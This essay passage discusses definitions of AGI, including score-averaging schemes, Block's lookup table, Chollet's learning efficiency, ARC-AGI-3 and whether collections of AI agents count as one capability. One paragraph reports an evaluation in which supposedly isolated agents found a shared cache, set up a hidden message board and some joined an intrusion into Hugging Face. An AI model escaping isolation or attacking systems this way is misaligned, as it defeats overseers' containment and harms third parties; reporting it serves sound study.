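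The equal weights are harder to defend. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and it includes reaction times and how quickly a system can move a mouse pointer. A faster chip could therefore raise a system's score on the Hendrycks scale without changing any of its answers. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they still want testers to measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

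Burnell and colleagues concede that parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that AI already has abilities humans lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. A human-based scale does not count these abilities. This is a serious drawback in a general measure of intelligence, but it matters little when testing whether a system has reached human breadth.

### What an average hides

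A system with full marks in nine abilities and nothing in the tenth would score 90%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for the complete absence of something essential, and proposes a family of stricter averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. If a system scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, its overall score is 62.5 for p = 1 and 40 for p = −1. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product, which is 50 in this example.

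Fourati then averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% to 24%. Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's ordinary average.

These numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With the scores in the table above, replacing GPT-5's zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while a trillionth gives about 4%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% of full marks would lift the geometric mean to about 54%, although the ordinary average would rise by only three points. Fourati's combined score is less sensitive than this, because half of it comes from averages that low scores pull down less.

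Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things and there is no particular reason they should agree.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system by its weakest results instead of averaging across abilities. The system's score in each family of abilities is its worst result on that family's tests, and it reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family. This fits the idea that one system must do everything, but a single badly designed test could keep a very capable system from reaching a higher level.

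Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the basic objection. They warn that a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. Although the average can mislead people about how close a system is to AGI, the objection doesn't affect their definition of AGI, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every ability.

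Requiring every ability creates a different problem, because some people lack one. A person deaf from birth would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, and under Fourati's stricter averages their overall score could fall close to zero. Deaf people are still generally intelligent, so an AI without hearing might be too, even though it would lack an ability the definition requires.

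## Whether a collection can handle tasks it was not built for

Suppose a government introduces a packaging tax that requires every shop to fill in a new form. A bookkeeper reads the rules, makes a few mistakes and gets the form right by the second week. A bookkeeping program that knows only the old taxes can't fill it in until somebody updates the program. A fixed toolset covers only certain tasks, and people keep creating new ones. But a single system that can't learn has the same problem, so the number of systems may matter less here than whether anything in them can learn.

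### Competence and learning ability

Drexler points out that people use "intelligent" both for competence, or what someone can do now, and for the ability to learn. They call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The two usually go together in humans, so few people notice the difference. Drexler separates them by imagining a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or neurological defect. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and we would still call them intelligent.

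Software routinely separates competence from the ability to learn. Each release of an AI system can work the same way for as long as it is used. Developers train some systems with rewards, but the trained system performs just as well when the rewards stop. Learning ability can also exist without competence. An untrained neural network can't play any game, but with its training procedure it may be able to learn many.

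Let q(s, t, e) be how well system s does task t after an amount of experience e with that task, and let a(t) be how well an average person does it. A test of competence asks whether

q(s, t, 0) ≥ a(t)

A test of learning ability measures how much experience a system needs before its score, q(s, t, e), reaches the average, a(t). In an invented example where the average is 100, a finished translation program might score 130 on translation immediately but 0 on the packaging form, however many examples it sees. A trainee might start at 10 on both tasks and reach 110 within a month.

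A fixed release can still learn a little while people use it. If a user explains a new card game to a language model, the model can often play it for the rest of the conversation, although its internal settings don't change. It may have to learn the game again the next day.

### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block thought a machine could have all the competence that a test can detect and no intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because people can type only a limited amount in an hour. For the sensible replies, the programmers might use those that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.

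A judge types sentence A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues for the hour. The machine would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant but aren't evidence of that person's skill. Block concludes that performance alone can't establish whether behaviour is intelligent, because that depends partly on how the system produces it.

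The table would even seem to learn. If a judge invented a game, explained the rules and started playing, the machine would make sensible moves because that conversation is on the list too. Recent news would be harder to handle, and Block suggests that the programmers could either imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years or update the list from time to time. Any learning that came from those updates would be done by the programmers rather than the machine.

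The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of common words, and still counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible opening messages. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply is fair if intelligence is defined as passing the test, but a practical test for AGI only has to work on machines that people could build.

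Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculates how long such a test would need to be:

1. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table that covers a fixed share of all n-bit conversations needs roughly 2ⁿ entries.
2. Estimates from physics put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber generously raises this to 10²⁰⁰.
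3. 2⁶⁷⁰ is more than 10²⁰⁰, and English carries about one bit per character. A conversation of 670 characters, or about 140 words, is therefore too long for any table that could exist. People speak that many words in less than a minute.

The judge has to choose questions at random from all possible ones, or the builders could store only the answers they expect to need. The judge also has to repeat the test to rule out luck. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations and passes if it handles more than three quarters of k random ones. By Shieber's formula, its chance of passing is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000 conversations.

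Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle and claims only to have defeated this argument, not to have shown that passing the test proves intelligence. McDermott goes further and questions whether the table would be unintelligent. Given an intelligent program, an automatic procedure could in principle work out all its replies in advance and store them in the table. The table would then be a faster version of the program, and it isn't obvious that it would no longer be intelligent.

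A toolset is much better than Block's table at handling new cases. A chess engine calculates moves in positions nobody has seen before, and a translation program translates new sentences. But each tool does this only within its own task, which somebody had to anticipate. Randomly chosen tasks would expose this limit, just as randomly chosen questions would expose the table's.

### Chollet's definition

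The AI researcher François Chollet makes learning the whole of the definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. It depends on the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets) and the generalisation difficulty (how different the task is from anything it has practised). Leaving out most of the details, the idea is

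efficiency = (skill gained × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new card game, and both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 30 units of practice and the other 180, the totals are 50 and 200, so the first is four times as efficient.

The denominator matters because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill, as ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded, puts it. A toolset is a set of skills that developers have added in this way, one at a time. It may be very useful, but its performance is weak evidence of how it would handle the next task. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that are new to the system and that its developers did not anticipate.

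*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Drexler's example of a scientist who can't form long-term memories supports this doubt, because such a person could still be brilliant at science while doing badly at any skill that takes more than one sitting to learn.

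### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

The ARC Prize Foundation's current test uses small games that the player has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

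The score for a level compares the number of actions the system took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is a middling result among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game:

score = (h / a)²

A system that takes 20 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, credit for beating the baseline is capped, and the testers stop a system that uses five times the human number of actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that an earlier preview ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, with up to 96,000 steps allowed in a single game. The two best entries in the preview competition tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, a strategy that earns almost no credit under the new scoring.

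The designers also check that each game is new. They ask whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions were 100 lines each and a joint program needed only 90, the games would probably be too similar. This rule makes the games harder for a fixed toolset, because a tool built for one game should be of little use in another. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

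To test how much specially built software could help, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses for three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The paper concludes that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game is among the three listed targets, so the harness seems to have carried over to one game it was not built for, though not to the other.

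The official ranking excludes systems specially prepared for the test but allows collections. The testers can't see what happens behind a company's interface, and they don't count tool calls or other internal operations as actions. A hundred programs cooperating behind one interface would therefore get one score. Symbolica AI built a system that is openly a collection. Its orchestrator leaves all interaction with the game to subagents, which report back in short summaries. The system solved all three public games in the preview, but its builders could study those games beforehand. The result is therefore better evidence that a collection can play those games than that it can learn an unfamiliar one.

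The score also leaves out much of Chollet's denominator, because it counts actions during the test but not the computing power behind each action or the training that came before. The foundation relies on secrecy and novelty to keep earlier training from helping too much. Such training may have helped on an earlier version of the test, where Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering. That suggests its training data included a good deal of ARC material.

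The other doubt is whether these tests cover a wide enough range of tasks. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht says nothing about the original puzzles is general and calls them "so specific and weird." The interactive games test more, but they are still games on a grid, so a system could master them quickly and still be slow to learn the packaging tax.

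### Adaptation instead of generality

Some researchers accept the emphasis on learning but want to abandon the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which Turing Award winner Yann LeCun co-wrote with three others, argues that humans are specialists too. It says that evolution made people good at the things that helped them survive, and that they think they are general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary programs beat him easily. On this view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only by human standards.

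Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent with its own claim to generality, and possible to assess. They find that the usual ones fail:

- Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is not feasible, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment.
- Definitions based on human abilities, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, are not consistent, because human abilities aren't general.
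- OpenAI's charter definition is not assessable, because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks.

The charge against Legg and Hutter is too harsh, because their formula ranks agents without requiring a high score everywhere and gives simple environments the most weight. The charge of inconsistency is mainly about the name. "As broad as a well-educated adult" is a clear enough target even if it isn't called general. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when they set a field's goal, which is true but doesn't make the target incoherent. Their complaint about the growing set of tasks is more serious, and it applies directly to the toolset definition.

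Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. But testers would still have to choose which tasks it should learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful", so their proposal still has part of the growing list's problem. Testers could estimate learning speed from a random sample instead of trying every task, but they would need to agree on which set of tasks to sample from.

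LeCun had made the argument about human specialisation before the paper came out, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called a system general if its design can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he said that human brains and AI foundation models both come close to this. He also thought it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

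Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is surely correct, but most possible problems have no pattern to find and no use to anyone, so failing at them is not much of a limitation. Hassabis's theoretical standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An ordinary computer with enough memory can carry out any computation that somebody writes a program for, but that doesn't make it a good learner. His point about chess is more persuasive. People created and learned chess, aircraft and tax law without an inherited talent for any of them, and a fixed toolset lacks that sort of breadth.

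### When a collection builds its own tools

Goldfeder and colleagues favour building the strongest specialists and combining them where necessary, rather than expecting one system to do everything. A collection could therefore meet their standard if it does the adapting itself. If engineers build every new specialist, the speed of adaptation partly reflects the engineers' work.

Drexler intends his pool to do this work itself, using services that develop other services. He notes that developing a new capability means building a system that has it, which need not change the system doing the building. In the packaging example, the pool would gain a program that can fill in the form, but the services that wrote and tested the program would not change. It seems reasonable to say that the pool has learned the task, much as a company gains an ability when it hires someone.

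How well a collection has learned a new task depends on the measure. Drexler contrasts people, who learn from their own experience in sequence, with AI systems, which can combine experience from many copies at once. Suppose a person needs 40 hours to learn to drive a new type of vehicle, while a pool of AI systems puts 1,000 vehicles on the road for four hours and trains a driver on the combined data. The pool takes a tenth of the time but uses 100 times as much experience. It easily beats the person on speed, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure, but does far worse on Chollet's measure, which is how efficiently a learner uses experience. An employer who needs a driver by Friday would care about speed, but efficiency matters more to a doctor facing a disease with 30 known patients, because running more copies can't produce more data.

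A fair test would therefore have to fix the data as well as the time, and also the task itself. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats an environment as different if the task's description, what an agent can observe or the actions it can take change, and it compares agents only when all three stay the same. Computing power is harder to match between a machine and a brain, but testers can limit the cost. Results are difficult to compare without such a limit. Chollet estimated that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on the original ARC test in an efficient setting and could cost about $3,000 in another.

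For the packaging form, the testers could freeze the collection before revealing the rules. They would give it and a group of bookkeepers the same instructions, 20 completed examples, budget and two-week deadline. The collection could build and use new tools during that time, but its developers could not add any. A fixed toolset would fail unless one of its tools happened to fit. A pool with good development services could pass, and so could a single model that wrote itself a program. A single model that couldn't learn the form would fail, however well its other abilities worked together.

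Human help is the condition most likely to cause arguments, because a collection might ask a person to explain an unclear rule, as a new bookkeeper would. Banning all questions would make the test harder for the collection than for the people. It would be better to give both the same access to an adviser and record the hours each uses. A collection that needs ten minutes of advice has done most of the learning itself, unlike one that needs three engineers for the whole two weeks.

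## When many specialised systems count as one capability

A collection of programs may become able to fill in a new form without any single program having learned anything. Whether the collection has learned therefore depends on whether it counts as one system. People who want an AGI to be unified often don't specify what it should have only one of, and there are at least five possibilities.

### Five meanings of "unified"

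A system could be unified because it is one trained model, with a single set of learned parameters used for every task. Majeed comes close to requiring this, writing that an AGI agent should match people in almost every domain with virtually no further changes, retraining or fine-tuning. Requiring one model is stricter than requiring one algorithm, because engineers can use the same algorithm to train separate models for chess and Go.

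Shared memory lets each part of a system use what the others have found out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single agent as having one stream of memory, in which each step of reasoning has access to all the earlier ones. Agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it.

Parts with common goals have some way to settle conflicts. A system with a lasting identity is still the same system after its parts change, so a commitment it made in March still holds in June. With one point of contact, an outsider can submit a task and get a result without knowing which part did the work.

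A healthy person has close equivalents of all five, so in everyday life there is little reason to separate them. Other things have some and not others:

| | One trained model | Shared memory | Common goals | Lasting identity | One point of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Usually |
| Market | No | Very little | No | Loosely | No |
| Chatbot that routes queries | No | Sometimes | Mostly | Yes, as a product | Yes |
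| Swarm of copies | Yes | Only if connected | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |

A company can build an airliner even though no employee could build one alone, so a group can have a capability without anything like a single trained model. But the company needs shared records, because the people who design the wing have to know what the engine weighs.

A market can supply every part of an airliner, but somebody has to order the parts and make sure they fit together. The market can build an airliner only in the sense that a set of tools can. This changes if one participant takes on the whole job and hires the others, as agents might do in a patchwork AGI. The group then works much like a temporary company.

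The chatbot in the table sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. It looks like one system to its users, but the two models may not share information. Suppose a user gets a proof from the expensive model and then asks for a simpler version of the second step. If the router sends this request to the cheap model without the earlier conversation, the cheap model won't have the proof it needs to answer.

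The swarm has the opposite problem. A thousand copies of a model have identical parameters, but if they can't communicate, none of them can build on what another has done. They may, however, find a way to communicate. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. The agents discovered a shared cache of software packages, improvised a message board and exchanged around 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had acquired an unplanned shared memory and a common goal that many, but not all, pursued. Both kinds of unity therefore come in degrees and can change while a system is running.

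For a claim about ability, shared memory, or at least a good enough exchange of information, seems the most important of the five. The parts must be able to combine their work on one job without an outsider carrying results between them. Common goals matter when the parts could get in each other's way. A single trained model may make both easier, but the company example shows that it isn't necessary.

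Definitions of AGI differ in the kind of unity they require, if any. A definition that counts a toolset as AGI requires none. A definition based on passing a test requires a point of contact, even if that is only a dispatcher. The integrated-agent definition requires parts that share information and goals. Its more demanding version, in which an AGI has worries and predispositions of its own, also seems to require a lasting identity.

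### Groups that are agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has aims and a view of how things are, and can act on that view to pursue its aims. A group can meet these conditions, but not reliably by taking a majority vote on every question.

Suppose three AI services advise a company on a contract. All three agree that the company should sign if and only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair.

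| | Reliable supplier? | Fair price? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service B | Yes | No | No |
| Service C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each service is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for signing and a majority also votes against signing. Drexler's voting example had a similar result for preferences, and he took it as a reason not to treat many agents as one. List and Pettit conclude instead that a group has to organise its reasoning. It could vote only on the two conditions and derive the decision from them, but then the company would sign even though two of the three services advised against it. It could also vote on everything, notice the contradiction and revise one of its answers.

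If the company signs, its decision follows from the group's view of the supplier and the price, not from what most members thought about signing. This is a good reason to treat the group as an agent rather than just a convenient name for its members. It also shows one way to combine services into a unified agent, something Drexler accepted was possible.

Companies often have procedures of this kind, such as boards and written policies. A market has none and doesn't need any, because buyers and sellers only have to agree on a price. The routing chatbot might tell a user on Monday that a supplier is reliable and deny it on Tuesday because another model answered. To count as a group agent, it would need a way to notice and resolve such contradictions. A swarm of copies of one language model would need this too, because the copies can give different answers to the same question.

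Being a group agent has little to do with being capable. A village council is a group agent but can do little, while markets help produce medicines and airliners without being agents. List and Pettit's account allows an integrated agent to consist of many systems, so it matters to anyone who defines AGI as such an agent, and much less to someone who judges systems only by their results.

Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes case studies in which teams of language models had to settle on a probability. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A team could adopt List and Pettit's procedure and still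 make both mistakes.

### Coders and writers

Imas, Koh and Legg have a model of what specialists gain by working together. Its purpose is to study how AI might change companies and wages, but it also gives a precise account of how a group can have an ability that its members lack. Their main example has 14 people:

| Role | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
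| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

If c is coding skill and w is writing skill, all-round competence is their harmonic mean:

L = 2 / (1/c + 1/w)

A coder with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing scores the harmonic mean of the two, 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A writer with the reverse skills scores the same. A team is scored the same way, using its members' average in each skill. Three coders and three writers average 5 in both, so the team scores 5, nearly three times any member's score. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

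The harmonic mean weights weaknesses heavily, which suits a company that sells software with a manual, because good code with an unreadable manual is not worth much. The gain from joining a team depends on using this mean. With an ordinary average, a coder working alone and the balanced team would both score 5, so nobody would gain any competence by joining. The model therefore supports treating specialists as one capability when a job needs all of their skills at once, but not when their jobs are unrelated.

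Adding more of the same specialist doesn't make a team more competent. A team of coders has a competence of 1.8 whether it has two members or two thousand. Similarly, copies of a single AI can do more work than one, but they are no more competent because they all have the same weaknesses.

A team's size also affects how much each member produces. If m is the number of members and k is their average coordination, then

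output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of keeping everyone coordinated. As long as k is below 1, this factor shrinks as the team grows, and output per member peaks at

m = 1.75 / (1 − k) − 1

For coders and writers, k is 0.75, so the best team has six members. Two balanced teams of six produce 165.3 units, while one team of twelve produces 158.9. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is "a little 'ad hoc'", so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

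The coordinators are the worst people in the example at both coding and writing. Alone, each would produce a little over 2 units. But adding one to each team raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, more than 8 units per coordinator. Someone who tested the 14 people one at a time would rank the coordinators last and miss their main contribution. An orchestrator in a collection of AI systems could likewise have no useful skill except getting the other systems to work together.

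Suppose a team's output grows in proportion to its size raised to the power k. If k were above 1, each new member would make the others more productive, and output per member would grow without limit. Imas and colleagues suggest that AI teams might reach this level because copies of a model can pass on their complete working state and pursue the same objective, while people forget things and have their own career interests. They cite a 2026 estimate by Ord that k is between 0.48 and 0.68, which means that doubling the number of agents would multiply output by only about 1.4 to 1.6. They add that this estimate probably understates the value of AI teams because it ignores how much sooner a team can finish.

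### When the definitions disagree

A few further calculations with the 14 people in Imas and colleagues' example show how definitions of AGI can conflict, though Imas and colleagues do not use the example to compare definitions.

The mean coding skill is (6 × 9 + 8 × 1) / 14, or about 4.43. The median is 1, because eight of the 14 people can barely code. Writing has the same mean and median. The individuals' mean all-round competence is (12 × 1.8 + 2 × 1) / 14, or about 1.69.

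The example also includes three invented AI systems. One is a generalist with skills of 4 and 4, and the other two are specialised tools, one with skills of 5 and 1 and the other with skills of 1 and 5.

| Standard | Score needed | Generalist (4, 4) | Two tools (5, 1) and (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median person on each task | 1 | Passes | Pass |
| Mean person on each task | 4.43 | Fails both tasks | Pass |
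| Specialist on each task | 9 | Fails both tasks | Fail |
| Average all-round competence, each system alone | 1.69 | Passes with 4 | Each fails with 1.67 |

The generalist has more than twice the all-round competence of the best human in the example, but it is below the mean on both tasks. Between them, the two tools are above the mean on both tasks, but neither is as competent all round as the average person. Someone who compares all-round scores could conclude that AGI had arrived with the generalist, while someone who wants an above-average tool for every task would conclude that it had not. If only the two tools were available, the first person would say AGI had not arrived and the second would say it had.

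AGI in the toolset sense can't arrive later than AGI in the single-system sense if both definitions use the same standard for each task. But here one person grades task by task and the other grades a combined score, so either definition can be met first. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about how many systems it can consist of and disagree only about which human standard to use.

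Connecting the two tools changes their score again. If they share all the work equally, as team members do in the model, their average skills are 3 and 3 and their competence is 3. If a dispatcher sends all the coding to one and all the writing to the other, users get skills of 5 and 5, and the competence is 5. The same two programs can therefore score 1.67, 3 or 5, depending on how people connect them. Human teams should be scored the same way, so a coder and a writer who each did only their own job would offer skills of 9 and 9.

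Imas and colleagues have two definitions of "minimal AGI" that disagree in a similar way. In the worked example, a minimal AGI at least matches the average person's all-round competence and coordination, isn't better than the best human at every task, and has coordination below 1. Their sample system has skills of 1.69 in both coding and writing, well under half the mean for either. In the general model, a minimal AGI is a system whose profile matches the average of some possible group of humans. The sample system seems to fail this definition, because any group of these 14 people that averaged 1.69 in both skills would consist mostly of coordinators and have an average coordination of about 0.93, while the system's is 0.78. An AI with the same profile as a coder would meet the definition, although it could hardly write. The first definition fits the usual idea of a general system better,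 since it puts some limit on how uneven a system's skills can be.

### What AI teams lose

The model doesn't establish how well real AI systems work together. Imas and colleagues believe they still work together poorly. Their evidence includes findings that teams of language-model agents fail on 41–87% of tasks and that adding agents lowers performance on sequential planning by 39–70%.

The first range comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers six systems built on the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3, each tested on a different benchmark. The study did not run a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the range shows that these teams often failed but not that dividing the work caused the failures. A single agent might have done worse. Only about 37% of the failures involved agents working at cross purposes. The rest came from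 poor system design or inadequate checking of the results, which can also affect a single agent. The published version of the paper covers more than 1,600 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks. These records help explain how teams fail, but they are weak evidence of how much dividing the work reduces performance.

The second range is better evidence because Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents directly. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

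- independent agents, whose answers a program simply put together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator directed the others
- a decentralised team, in which the agents debated with one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents

Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time. The teams' success rates ranged from 17.0% for independent agents to 34.6% for the hybrid team.

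One task was to craft a stone wall. A single agent took three steps: looking up the recipe, putting the stone in the crafting grid and making the wall. A centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall. The recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting was worth assigning. The agents' messages used up computing power they needed for planning.

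These losses are real, but they come from tasks with little work to divide. The budget also affects the result, because a team got no more computing power than a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps. Equal budgets are the right way to isolate the effect of teamwork, but they leave out a practical reason to use a team, which is that it can apply more computing power at once and finish sooner.

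Imas and colleagues also write that uncoordinated agents amplify errors up to 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents did. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Another source of loss is that agents may duplicate each other's work. In experiments published in 1913, Max Ringelmann found that people pulling a rope together each pulled less hard than they did alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, fitted the same curve to Ringelmann's data and to language models that debated the answers to questions. If a group has N members, the curve gives it an effective size of

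N^t

With t = 1 no member's contribution would be lost, and with t = 0 the group would be equivalent to one member. The fitted value was 0.55 for rope pulling, 0.13 for difficult mathematics problems and 0.01 for difficult exam questions. Eight people pulling a rope were therefore equivalent to about 3.1 people, while eight debating models were equivalent to about 1.3 models on the mathematics problems and 1.02 on the exam questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the comparison a structural analogy and don't suggest that the models were slacking.

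In a debate, every agent works on the same question, so an extra agent helps only if it notices something the others missed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the same point about research. If two teams do the same work and write the same paper, the second paper is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can do different things at the same time and combine the results. Many copies of a system should therefore not count as much more capable than one copy unless they can find ways to divide the work.

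Coordination among agents is apparently hard to train. When developers train agents together, the agents tend to settle into working independently. OpenAI has run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems, such as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and most of the rest to what one agent can do over a long period. If Brown is right, a single agent has most of the ability of these groups.

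### When teams do better

Kim and colleagues also found large gains on a test of financial analysis, where single agents scored 34.9% on average and centralised teams scored 63.1%, about 81% higher. Even the independent agents scored 57% higher than single agents. The work divides naturally, because one agent can read company filings while others look at the news and the company's operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

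In the paper's 2026 revision, which added two benchmarks, the gaps between teams and single agents were smaller on the other tests. The best kind of team beat single agents by about 9% at finding information on the web and about 6% at office tasks. Every kind of team did slightly to moderately worse than single agents at fixing software. The average effect of using a team across all the tests was −0.3%, despite the huge difference between finance and planning.

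Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that teams will become less useful for any fixed set of tasks as models improve, because one agent will be able to do more of them alone. But OpenAI's models were an exception on the financial test, scoring 46.5% alone, just over the threshold, and 79% in centralised teams.

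The best way to organise a team also depends on the task. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, simulated groups of 2 to 16 agents on 30 mathematical problems. The agents were simple optimisers, not language models, and a "specialist" could interpret only a few of the others. Groups in which most agents could interpret one another did better at generating solutions, choosing between them and coordinating. When the agents had conflicting objectives, groups of specialists with a few generalists to mediate did better.

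The results also depended on how far each agent could search at each step. With a wide search, eight agents that couldn't interpret each other at all did 6.7% better than eight that could all interpret each other. With a very narrow search, the eight that could interpret each other did 7.3% better. Meluso and colleagues explain that information about the others helps an agent choose a direction when it can take only small steps, but gives it too many possibilities to consider when it can search widely. Greater unity, in the sense of agents understanding one another better, therefore doesn't always improve performance.

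A team can still count as one capability when it performs worse than one agent working alone, as the planning teams did. It would be odd to count a team as one system only when teamwork helps.

People already treat large groups as single competitors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans, and lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four ways to get there. If a company can be compared with a collective of AI agents, it is hard to see why a collective should be ruled out for the lower standard of AGI. But the comparison has to match, because a team that does better than one average person may still do worse than a good company.

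A team of agents also needs to be tested as a whole. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that interaction can make the agents' existing faults more or less common and can add faults that no agent has by itself. Testing the agents one at a time would miss these faults, as well as the gains in financial analysis.

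## Whether AGI needs language and emotion

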